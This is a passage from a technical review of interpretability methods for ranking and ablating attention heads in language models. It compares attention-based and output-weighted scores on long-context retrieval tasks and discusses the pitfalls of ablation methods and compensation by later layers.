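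A head can read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" because it reads the residual stream at that position, which in later layers holds more than the token itself. An earlier head may have moved the name there from elsewhere in the passage, in which case the later head only copies it. The token-matching score would miss this copying.

Gema and colleagues tested their score on NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle. The model has to know, for instance, which city a landmark is in. The best head's token-matching score fell from 0.97 on the literal test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the fall to the mismatch between the attended token and the generated one.

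That is probably the main reason, but others may contribute. A head could still score above zero by attending to the character's name, which must appear in the text because the model has no other source for it. The needle may be harder to locate when the question doesn't share its wording, and a head's largest weight may then fall outside it. The original score also divides by the number of tokens in the needle. If Gema and colleagues kept that denominator, even a perfect copying head would score well below 1 on NoLiMa, where the answer is only a small part of the needle.

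To find out which heads matter, the researchers ranked all the heads in six models (Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, and OLMo-3.1 32B). They used NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and only trials that the model answered correctly. They then ablated the top 5 to 50 heads by replacing their queries with an average query, and tested the models on 800 other trials. They measured success with ROUGE-L, the share of the correct answer that appears in the model's output in the right order.

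Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Removing the five heads with the highest span contrast lowered the score to 0.321, while removing the top five by literal token matching gave 0.406. The table shows the results for 50 heads, about 4 percent of the model's total.

| Heads ranked by | Task used for the ranking | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | NoLiMa | 0.000 |
| Attention mass | NoLiMa | 0.148 |
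| Token matching | Literal needle test | 0.292 |
| Token matching | NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were removed. Token matching therefore still found some heads that mattered for NoLiMa, especially when Gema and colleagues ranked the heads on the literal test. In the other five models, too, removing heads chosen by logit contribution lowered the score more than removing heads chosen by either version of token matching. Removing 50 heads chosen by logit contribution brought ROUGE-L close to zero in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was 0.077.

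The heads also seem to be specific to retrieval. Without them, the models could still do simple arithmetic and answer questions from memory, such as which country a city belongs to.

But removing the same heads also hurt performance on the literal needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. One would expect this if some of the top heads copy the answer's name once the model has found the right passage.

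### Changing only the output term

The span contrast differs from token matching in several ways. It uses the write vectors, counts attention to every token of the needle instead of only the most-attended one, doesn't require a matching token, and compares the needle with other text. It also uses a ranking from the same task as the test, while the stronger version of token matching uses one from a different task. So we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.000 and 0.292 is due to the write vectors.

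Gema and colleagues therefore ran a control that replaces the logit contribution $\phi_{ij}$ with the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. The resulting score is the attention mass on the needle, corrected for length. By Proposition 1, the span contrast reduces to this quantity when the readout is constant. This is the most informative experiment in the paper for our question because the two rankings differ only in the output term.

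| Model | More damaging ranking | ROUGE-L with 50 heads removed (logit contribution / attention mass) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Logit contribution | 0.000 / 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | Logit contribution | 0.077 / 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Logit contribution | Not stated |
| Qwen3-14B | About equal | Not stated |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | About equal | Not stated |
| Gemma-3-27B | Attention mass | Not stated |

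In Qwen3-8B, switching from literal token matching to attention mass on NoLiMa lowers ROUGE-L by 0.144, and adding the output term lowers it by another 0.148. So about half of the advantage over token matching in this model comes from measuring attention on NoLiMa and no longer requiring the tokens to match, rather than from the write vectors.

The output term matters a great deal in Qwen3-32B and hardly at all in two other models. In Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 or 50 heads does more damage when they are chosen by the ranking without the output term. Gema and colleagues conclude that the term makes the ranking more reliable but not always stronger. The results support this, though six models from three families are a small sample for a claim about reliability.

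Ranking heads by attention mass can work well even when many heads write something unhelpful. The two rankings only need to agree on which heads are in the top 50, not on their order. Many heads probably attend little to the needle when the model answers, and both scores will rank those low. The rankings can differ only where a head attends to the needle but doesn't write towards the answer, or attends to it moderately but has an unusually large readout. The ablation may also favour attention mass, because it works by removing a head's selective attention.

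The control doesn't separate direction from length either. Replacing $\phi_{ij}$ with $\alpha_{ij}$ removes both, so some of the output term's advantage could come from heads that write longer vectors. Ranking heads by norm-weighted attention on the needle would test this. If that ranking did about as well as the logit contribution, differences in vector length between heads would explain most of the advantage. If it did no better than attention mass, direction would be the more likely explanation. Cunningham and Cirone found that direction explained much more of the variation than length did in Llama-3.1-8B, but they measured direction relative to the layer's output, not to an answer.

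### Ablating the lowest-ranked heads

These experiments risk being circular. The ranking selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them will tend to lower that logit even if they retrieve nothing. To address this, Gema and colleagues also removed the heads with the most negative span contrasts, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from irrelevant text. ROUGE-L stayed about as high as with random heads removed. They conclude that a large contribution is not enough unless it comes from the needle.

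This control is not fully conclusive because a negative contrast is ambiguous, and some of these heads may be reading the needle and suppressing the answer. If removing such a head has any effect, it should help the model, so finding no harm is unsurprising.

Even when a head does promote the answer from irrelevant text, this kind of ablation may not remove its contribution. With an average query, the head spreads its attention over the whole text, nearly all of which is irrelevant, so it may add about as much to the answer's logit as before. A stronger control would measure the two parts of the contrast separately, select heads with a large positive contribution from outside the needle, and set their output to zero. If the model still answered correctly, the circularity objection would be much weaker.

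### Transfer to other long-context tasks

Gema and colleagues also removed the top 50 heads while the models worked on two tasks, MuSiQue and BABILong, that were not used to rank the heads. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. BABILong questions are about where an object is after a series of movements, and the text mixes descriptions of those movements with unrelated narrative.

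For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across all six models and both tasks, removing the logit-contribution heads caused the largest drop in accuracy in six of the twelve results, and a drop of at least 0.10 in eight. Removing random heads changed accuracy by more than 0.05 only once.

Literal token matching did better on MuSiQue than on BABILong. On MuSiQue, its top heads were more important than the logit-contribution heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues suggest that questions with several steps need both literal and non-literal retrieval. This is plausible, since a model has to find a name in one paragraph and then look for the same name in another. On BABILong, removing the token-matching heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while removing the logit-contribution heads lowered it in all six.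 The text in BABILong mentions each place many times, so a head that matches words well will often find the wrong mention.

These results compare heads chosen by logit contribution only with heads chosen by token matching and with random heads. They show that heads chosen on NoLiMa often matter on other tasks, but they don't show whether the output term is the reason. Testing that would require removing the heads with the highest attention mass on NoLiMa and evaluating the models on the same two tasks.

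### Selecting heads by the change in the output

In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) define a retrieval head by how the model's output changes when the head loses access to most of the text. They explicitly reject scores based only on attention, partly because those scores leave out the values. Gema and colleagues mistakenly list DuoAttention among the methods that measure only where heads attend.

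Their aim is to save memory. Some heads keep the keys and values of the whole text, while the others keep only those of the first tokens and the most recent ones. To decide which heads need everything, Xiao and colleagues run both versions of each head and mix the results:

$$g \cdot (\text{output with the full text}) + (1 - g) \cdot (\text{output with first and recent tokens only})$$

Each head, or each group of heads that share keys and values, has a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that starts at 1. Training adjusts only these numbers. It penalizes differences between the model's last hidden state and the original model's, and it also penalizes the sum of the $g$ values, which pushes them towards zero. Heads that still have a high $g$ at the end keep the full text.

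What does this measure in terms of attention and write vectors? Let $m$ be the share of a head's attention that falls on the first and recent tokens, $\hat{w}_K$ the attention-weighted average of their write vectors, and $\hat{w}_R$ the same average for the rest of the text. The full output is $m\,\hat{w}_K + (1-m)\,\hat{w}_R$. With the rest of the text removed, the output is $\hat{w}_K$, so it changes by

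$$(1 - m)\,(\hat{w}_K - \hat{w}_R)$$

The attention pattern determines only the factor $1-m$. For example, a head with 0.4 of its attention on the middle of the text changes its output by 0.04 if the two averages are 0.1 apart. A head with 0.1 of its attention there changes its output by 0.2 if they are 2 apart. An attention-based method would keep the full text for the first head, although the second head's output changes more without it. Since Xiao and colleagues measure the change at the end of the model, their $g$ also depends on how later layers transform the difference.

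They compared their selection with one based on attention patterns, using the same artificial data for both. On Mistral-7B, the heads they selected were clearly better at preserving the model's ability to repeat a random passkey hidden in a 30,000-word text. The test favours their method somewhat, because they trained $g$ on the same kind of task and under the same restriction. But the result shows that attention patterns can be a poor basis for choosing heads even when retrieval is completely literal.

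DuoAttention would give a high $g$ to a head that suppresses a token from far back in the text, because that also changes the last hidden state. This suits saving memory, where the aim is to preserve what the model does, but it means that a high $g$ doesn't show that a head helps produce the answer. The training data also require only literal recall, since the model has to repeat ten 32-word passkeys. Heads that matter only for questions like those in NoLiMa could therefore get a low $g$, even though the method takes the write vectors into account.

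### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Another comparison comes from work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) covers 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compares each head's induction score with a score based on what the head writes.

The second score is used to find function vectors, which encode a task such as giving the opposite of a word. The experimenter averages a head's output over many prompts for the same task, then shuffles the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and replaces the head's output on that prompt with the average. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. Since the average covers prompts with many different answers, it can hardly contain the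 answer to the new question. The head must be supplying information about the task, which later layers use to find the answer.

The induction score and the function-vector score select largely different heads. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 percent of heads by each score and found no overlap in seven models and an overlap of 5 to 15 percent in the others. The scores are still related, because in most models the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors.

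To correct for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads that scored high on one measure but kept those in the top 2 percent on the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

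This weakens one piece of evidence for ranking heads by attention, the ablation of heads with high prefix matching scores in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. According to Yin and Steinhardt, some of those heads mattered because they carried function vectors, and they were selected only because heads that carry function vectors also tend to have high prefix matching scores.

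The induction score did better on another measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A model normally predicts the 500th better because it has more context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, and induction heads are well suited to predicting those repetitions.

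However, the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of attention and output. The function-vector score is measured by intervening on prompts with examples, so it would be expected to predict the effects of another intervention on similar prompts. The induction score is measured on repeated random strings and captures only one kind of attention. To isolate the output term, Yin and Steinhardt would have needed a score for attention to the relevant parts of the examples, measured on the same prompts, like the attention-mass control on NoLiMa.

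### Tasks where the pattern was a good guide

Attention-only scores identified important heads when the task was to repeat text, as in the literal needle test and predicting later tokens in a document. They were also competitive on MuSiQue in three models. But research on negation shows that attention can be informative even without literal repetition.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When eight recent models answered the first question correctly, they gave the same answer to the second in 37 to 71 percent of cases. To study the mechanism, the researchers used cases where the model switched to another suitable answer, mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT.

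Between the two prompts, both the attention weights and the write vectors can change. Write $\alpha'_{ij}$ and $w'_j$ for their values in the negated prompt. Leaving aside the inserted word itself, the change in a head's output is

$$\sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,w_j + \sum_j \alpha'_{ij}\,(w'_j - w_j)$$

If the write vectors stay the same, the second sum is zero and the whole change comes from attention. Yoon and colleagues tested the two parts separately for the tokens that identify the original answer, such as "Spain". Changing the attention weights produced most of the effect, and changing the value vectors produced little.

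Several heads in the middle layers attend less to "Spain" when the question contains "not". On the ordinary question, these heads read "Spain" and write in favour of "Madrid", turning one token into another, as heads do in non-literal retrieval. The token-matching score would not detect them. But a drop in their attention to "Spain" is still a good sign that they support "Madrid" less, because what they write from "Spain" has hardly changed.

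Yoon and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their attention weights changed, without using the write vectors. When they restored the top heads' outputs to their values on the ordinary question, the model's preference moved back towards the original answer more than when they restored the outputs of random heads.

A copy-suppressing head lowers the logit of an unwanted token by attending to it more, while the heads that respond to "not" lower the logit of "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" less. An analyst who sees attention to a relevant token rise therefore needs to know the sign of the head's readout before concluding anything about the answer. With that sign, and if the write vectors are stable between the two prompts, the analyst can tell from the change in attention which way the token's contribution moved.

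## Where output-weighted measures also miss a head's effect

Even when a head's attention mass and logit contribution agree exactly, removing the head may have an effect that neither would predict. Both scores are measured during a normal run of the model. The effect of removing the head also depends on what later layers do with its output, how other components respond to its removal, and what the experimenter replaces its output with.

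### The direct-path assumption

The logit contribution measures what a head's output adds to the answer's logit along the direct path from the residual stream to the unembedding. It equals the head's full effect on that logit only if later heads and MLPs neither transform nor cancel what the head wrote, the final normalisation stays fixed, and other heads don't compensate when the head is removed.

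Gema and colleagues consider the normalisation the least serious of these problems. They say that it rescales all heads by about the same factor at a given step, so it doesn't change their ranking. This is only approximately true. Let $x$ be the final residual stream and $\rho$ its root mean square, with the gains folded into $u_y$ as before. To first order, a head's output $o_i$ changes the logit by

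$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\langle u_y, o_i \rangle - \frac{\langle u_y, x \rangle\, \langle x, o_i \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

The logit contribution omits the second term, which subtracts the part of the output that points along $x$. That part only changes the stream's length, and the normalisation undoes the change. For example, let $x = (3, 4)$ and $u_y = (1, 0)$. A head that writes $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a logit contribution of 0.6, and one that writes $(0.5, 0)$ has 0.5. With the second term included, the values in the bracket are 0 and 0.32, so the order reverses.

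Cancellation by later layers is a bigger problem. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. An earlier head then gets credit for a vector that never reaches the output, and the head that removes it gets a negative score. The sum of the two scores is correct, but neither score measures the effect of removing the head it belongs to.

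*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found that a head's direct contribution can overstate or understate the effect of ablating it. In a Phi model, one head added more to the lead of the sign the model wrote than any MLP layer did (2.89 on one kind of problem and 3.99 on another). Ablating it changed the lead by only −0.46, and even this effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated. In a Gemma model, late heads had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them still changed the lead on one kind of problem because later MLPs used their output.

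The logit contribution also leaves out a head's effect on rival tokens, as copy suppression showed. Gema and colleagues state in their Corollary 3 that increasing this contribution lowers the model's loss on the right answer, to first order, but their gradient also includes terms for the other tokens. Suppose the answer and one rival each have a probability of 0.5, and a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and 2 to the rival's. The loss changes by about $-0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = +0.5$, so the head makes the answer less likely even though its logit contribution is positive.

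### A learned correction for later layers

The tuned lens is one way to allow for later layers. For each layer $l$, researchers train a matrix $A_l$ and a bias so that the residual stream after that layer, once transformed, predicts the model's final output as well as possible. Gema and colleagues use it to correct the logit contribution:

$$\phi^{\text{lens}}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \langle u_y, w_j A_l \rangle$$

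Subtracting the score for the rest of the text from the score for the relevant span cancels the bias. The corrected score is still attention times a readout, so Proposition 1 applies to it too.

Gema and colleagues say that a linear map can in principle capture how later heads change what a head writes, but not how later MLPs change it. This holds for heads only if their attention weights stay the same. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small attends more to a token when earlier layers predict it more strongly, so its response is not linear. A tuned lens learns which directions predict the output, but later layers may not use all of them.

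They tested the tuned-lens correction on Gemma-3-27B, where removing the heads chosen by attention mass had done more damage than removing those chosen by logit contribution. With 20 heads removed, ROUGE-L was 0.118 for heads chosen by attention mass and 0.369 for heads chosen by logit contribution. If the direct-path assumption caused this reversal, the tuned lens should remove it.

The corrected score closed much of the gap when many heads were removed. When few were removed, choosing them by uncorrected logit contribution did more damage than using either of the other rankings. Gema and colleagues conclude that, in this model, attention to the needle carries more causal information than any linear measure of the output they tried. That conclusion fits the results for 20 and 50 heads but not those for the smallest sets.

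With and without the correction, the top-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 35 to 60, although two heads in layer 11 appeared only with the tuned lens. The concentration in late layers in this model is therefore probably not just a result of ignoring what happens after the head.

### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching includes nonlinear effects because the rest of the model runs after the patch. Gema and colleagues patched each head of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B into a run where they had removed or scrambled the needle.

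In Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads that helped the right answer most were also in the top ten by logit contribution. In Gemma-3-12B, three were. Two random sets of ten from more than a thousand heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the two scores are related, but they give mostly different lists of the ten most important individual heads. Gema and colleagues accordingly describe their top heads as important together and do not claim that each one matters by itself.

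In Gemma-3-12B, the logit contribution also ranks several heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, near the top. Patching does not. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations and say that they can't decide between them:

- The scores may be an artefact of the direct path. Later layers have many opportunities to cancel or change what a head in layer 0 writes.
- The heads may belong to a group with parallel paths, so that changing one head makes little difference even though the group matters.

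The second explanation fits an experiment that removes a head better than it fits the one they ran, which patched heads into a run without the needle. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, removing either has no effect, but patching either into that run should restore the answer. Patching in this direction misses heads that work only in combination, so the explanation could still be right if the layer-0 heads work only with other heads.

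The architecture gives another reason to doubt that these heads retrieve anything by themselves. A head in layer 0 reads only token embeddings, so its attention depends on the current token, the source tokens and their positions. It can't use the meaning of the question to choose a passage. It could attend to an unusual name and copy it, which would give it a high logit contribution whenever that name was the answer.

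### What different ablations remove

Patching and ablation both need a replacement value, and the choice of value affects the result. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing adds misleading information. Spoofing may make the model process the input as if it were a different text, or put the model into a state that never occurred in training.

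Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including any vector it adds to every text. If later layers depend on that vector, they receive misleading input. Mean ablation keeps the head's average output and removes the variation around it. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen text, which is a realistic vector but may carry specific information that is wrong for the current text.

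Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $M(x, a)$ is its output when the component is fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the text can have a lower expected loss than the best fixed $a$, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over fixed replacements.

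Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence about two people with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, and 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation. They attribute all the extra damage to spoofing. If they are right, zero ablation greatly overstates how much the model needs the information in a typical component.

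Mean and optimal ablation replace a head's output with a constant, so they can miss a head whose constant output is useful. If a head writes the same vector $c$ on every prompt for a task, both methods replace its output with $c$ and do no damage, even if the model fails without that vector. Heads that carry function vectors come close to this case, since their average output over a task's prompts is enough to convey the task. Zero ablation would detect such a head. The better method therefore depends on whether one wants to test if the model needs the head's output or only its variation between texts.

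The choice of ablation method also affects how heads are ranked, so two experiments can disagree about which heads matter even if neither contains an error. Li and Janson compared zero, mean and optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

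Coding errors can also hide a head's effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's values before the output matrix with zeroing the entries at the same head's index after it. The matrix mixes the heads, so the later entries don't belong to any one head. In GPT-2 small, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057 and no head in common among their top five. The faulty method, zeroing after the matrix, came from existing code, so some published rankings may have the same problem.

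### Replacing the query

Gema and colleagues' main experiments replace a head's query with its average over 50 trials. This leaves the write vectors unchanged unless ablating heads in earlier layers has altered the head's input, so the experiments mainly test the attention pattern.

Let $\beta_{ij}$ be the head's attention weights after the replacement. If the write vectors stay fixed, the head's direct contribution to the answer's logit changes by

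$$\sum_j (\beta_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\, r_j$$

When every position has the same readout, as Proposition 1 requires, this change is zero because both sets of weights sum to one. Replacing the query could still have an indirect effect by changing other parts of the output that later layers use.

When a head's readouts are nearly equal across tokens, its span contrast can be much larger than the effect of spreading its attention evenly. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a short needle in a long text, with a readout of 2 on the needle and 1.8 everywhere else. Its span contrast is about 1.6 and its total contribution is 1.96. Zeroing the head lowers the logit by 1.96 through the direct path, but spreading its attention evenly lowers it by only about 0.16.

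With $N$ source positions, a score designed to predict the direct effect of even attention would be

$$\sum_j \left(\alpha_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\right) r_j$$

This score is the head's normal contribution minus what it would contribute with even attention. Gema and colleagues did not test it. Their logit contribution lacks this subtraction, which may partly explain why it doesn't always beat attention mass. The span contrast can be large even for a head that contributes almost as much after its query is replaced.

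An average query doesn't necessarily produce approximately even attention, although it has been described as doing so. A fixed query can still match some keys better than others, and it may match an attention sink strongly. Suppose a head has a readout of 2 on ordinary tokens and 0 on the sink, and the sink normally gets 0.2 of the attention. The head then contributes 1.6 to the logit. If the average query gives the sink 0.9 of the attention, the contribution falls to 0.2, whereas even attention in a long text would raise it to almost 2. Replacing the head's query with an average one could therefore weaken the head's effect or strengthen it.

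The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently. Its account of the experiments specifies an average query, but its software notes describe code that sets the queries to zero. A zero query gives every source position the same score, which makes attention exactly even, so the two versions can have different effects.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by directly setting the attention weights equal. It also calls this mean ablation, although the procedure is very different from replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset. Readers comparing ablation results therefore have to check what the experimenters replaced.

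### Compensation by the rest of the model

Even a well-chosen ablation can make an important head look unimportant if other components compensate for its loss. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation on the two-name task that Li and Janson used. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the fall in that name's lead with the heads' direct contribution to it.

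If the rest of the model did not respond, the two would be equal. The actual relation is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $H$ is the fall in the lead and $D$ is the direct contribution removed. $R$ is the gain from copy-suppressing heads that now suppress the right name less, and $B$ is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute. $N$ here is the effect of the final normalisation. The identity holds by definition, apart from small numerical errors, so the experiment's purpose is to find the size of each term.

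In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads reduced the lead by 0.97 logits less than the direct contributions predicted. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of the difference and other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for the normalisation.

To compare model sizes, Gupta and colleagues removed direct contributions of about 0.8 logits from six Pythia models and tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. For the last column of the table, they held the suppressing heads and the main compensating heads at their normal outputs to prevent the response.

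| Model | Removed ($D$) | Weaker suppression ($R$) | Other heads | MLPs and normalisation | Fall in the lead ($H$) | Fall with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
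| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly increased the correct name's lead. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that these heads did nothing useful. In the 12B model, the rest of the network made up for about a third of the loss, so ablation reflected the heads' direct contribution more closely.

With the responses blocked, the direct contribution predicted the fall well in the 410M and 1B models, but in the 2.8B model the fall was twice as large as predicted. The removed heads may also have contributed to the answer through later components. The blocking itself may also have added to the fall, because heads held at their normal outputs no longer match the changed input around them. This would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

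Compensation occurs even without the unnatural step of setting outputs to zero. Gupta and colleagues also rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M very coarsely, which left the heads active but less accurate. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54. All of these results come from one kind of templated sentence, so the amounts may be quite different for long-context retrieval.

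### Backup or released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating heads are already active before any damage, rather than being backups that switch on after it. A component that normally opposes an upstream signal in proportion to its strength will oppose it less when the signal is weaker, so the output looks as if something had repaired it.

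To test this, they changed the upstream signal gradually. Four models had to judge statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and those for its false counterpart. A strength $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. For a downstream component $r$, they found that the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

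$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, whereas a backup that switched on only after serious damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. The final normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response that was checked.

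The results fit a gradual response better than a sudden switch, though another smooth curve might fit just as well. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output directions promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other components could behave differently. They argue that zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by an unmeasured amount, so results from the three methods are hard to compare.

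The weaker suppression in Pythia-410M fits this account well. The evidence from the 1B model is less clear, because nearly all its compensation came from heads outside the suppressing set, and a single head supplied most of the positive response. That head may be a true backup or a suppressing head that the selection criteria missed. Measuring its contribution before the ablation would help distinguish the two.

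If the rest of the model offset the same fraction of every head's contribution, logit contributions would overstate the heads' effects but rank them correctly. When the fractions differ, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if the model offsets 90 percent of one head's contribution of 1.0 and 30 percent of another's contribution of 0.6, their effects are 0.10 and 0.42.

Attention patterns can also change in response to an intervention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally" by weakening the information that certain heads use to find the name. They needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suggest that without this freezing, later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop. If so, a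 head that attends little to the answer in a normal run can still take over.

For each measure, the table lists an assumption that must hold for the measure to give a head's effect on the model, and a result that counts against that assumption.

| Measure | Assumption | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | Attention to relevant text helps the answer | A head in GPT-2 small lowers the logits of tokens it attends to |
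| Norm-weighted attention | Longer write vectors matter more, whatever their direction | In Cunningham and Cirone's tests, including direction improved the choice of tokens to remove |
| Logit contribution | Later layers leave the write unchanged | The Phi head with the largest direct contribution had almost no effect in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* |
| Tuned-lens contribution | One linear map describes the later layers | The correction only partly removed the reversal in Gemma-3-27B |
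| Zero ablation | Zero is a neutral replacement | In Li and Janson's test, the best constant did 11.1 percent of the damage for the median component |
| Ablation of any kind | Other components do not respond | Pythia-410M made up for the whole loss in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues |
| Query replacement | The head's effect comes from selective attention | None measured; the derivation shows no direct effect when readouts are equal |
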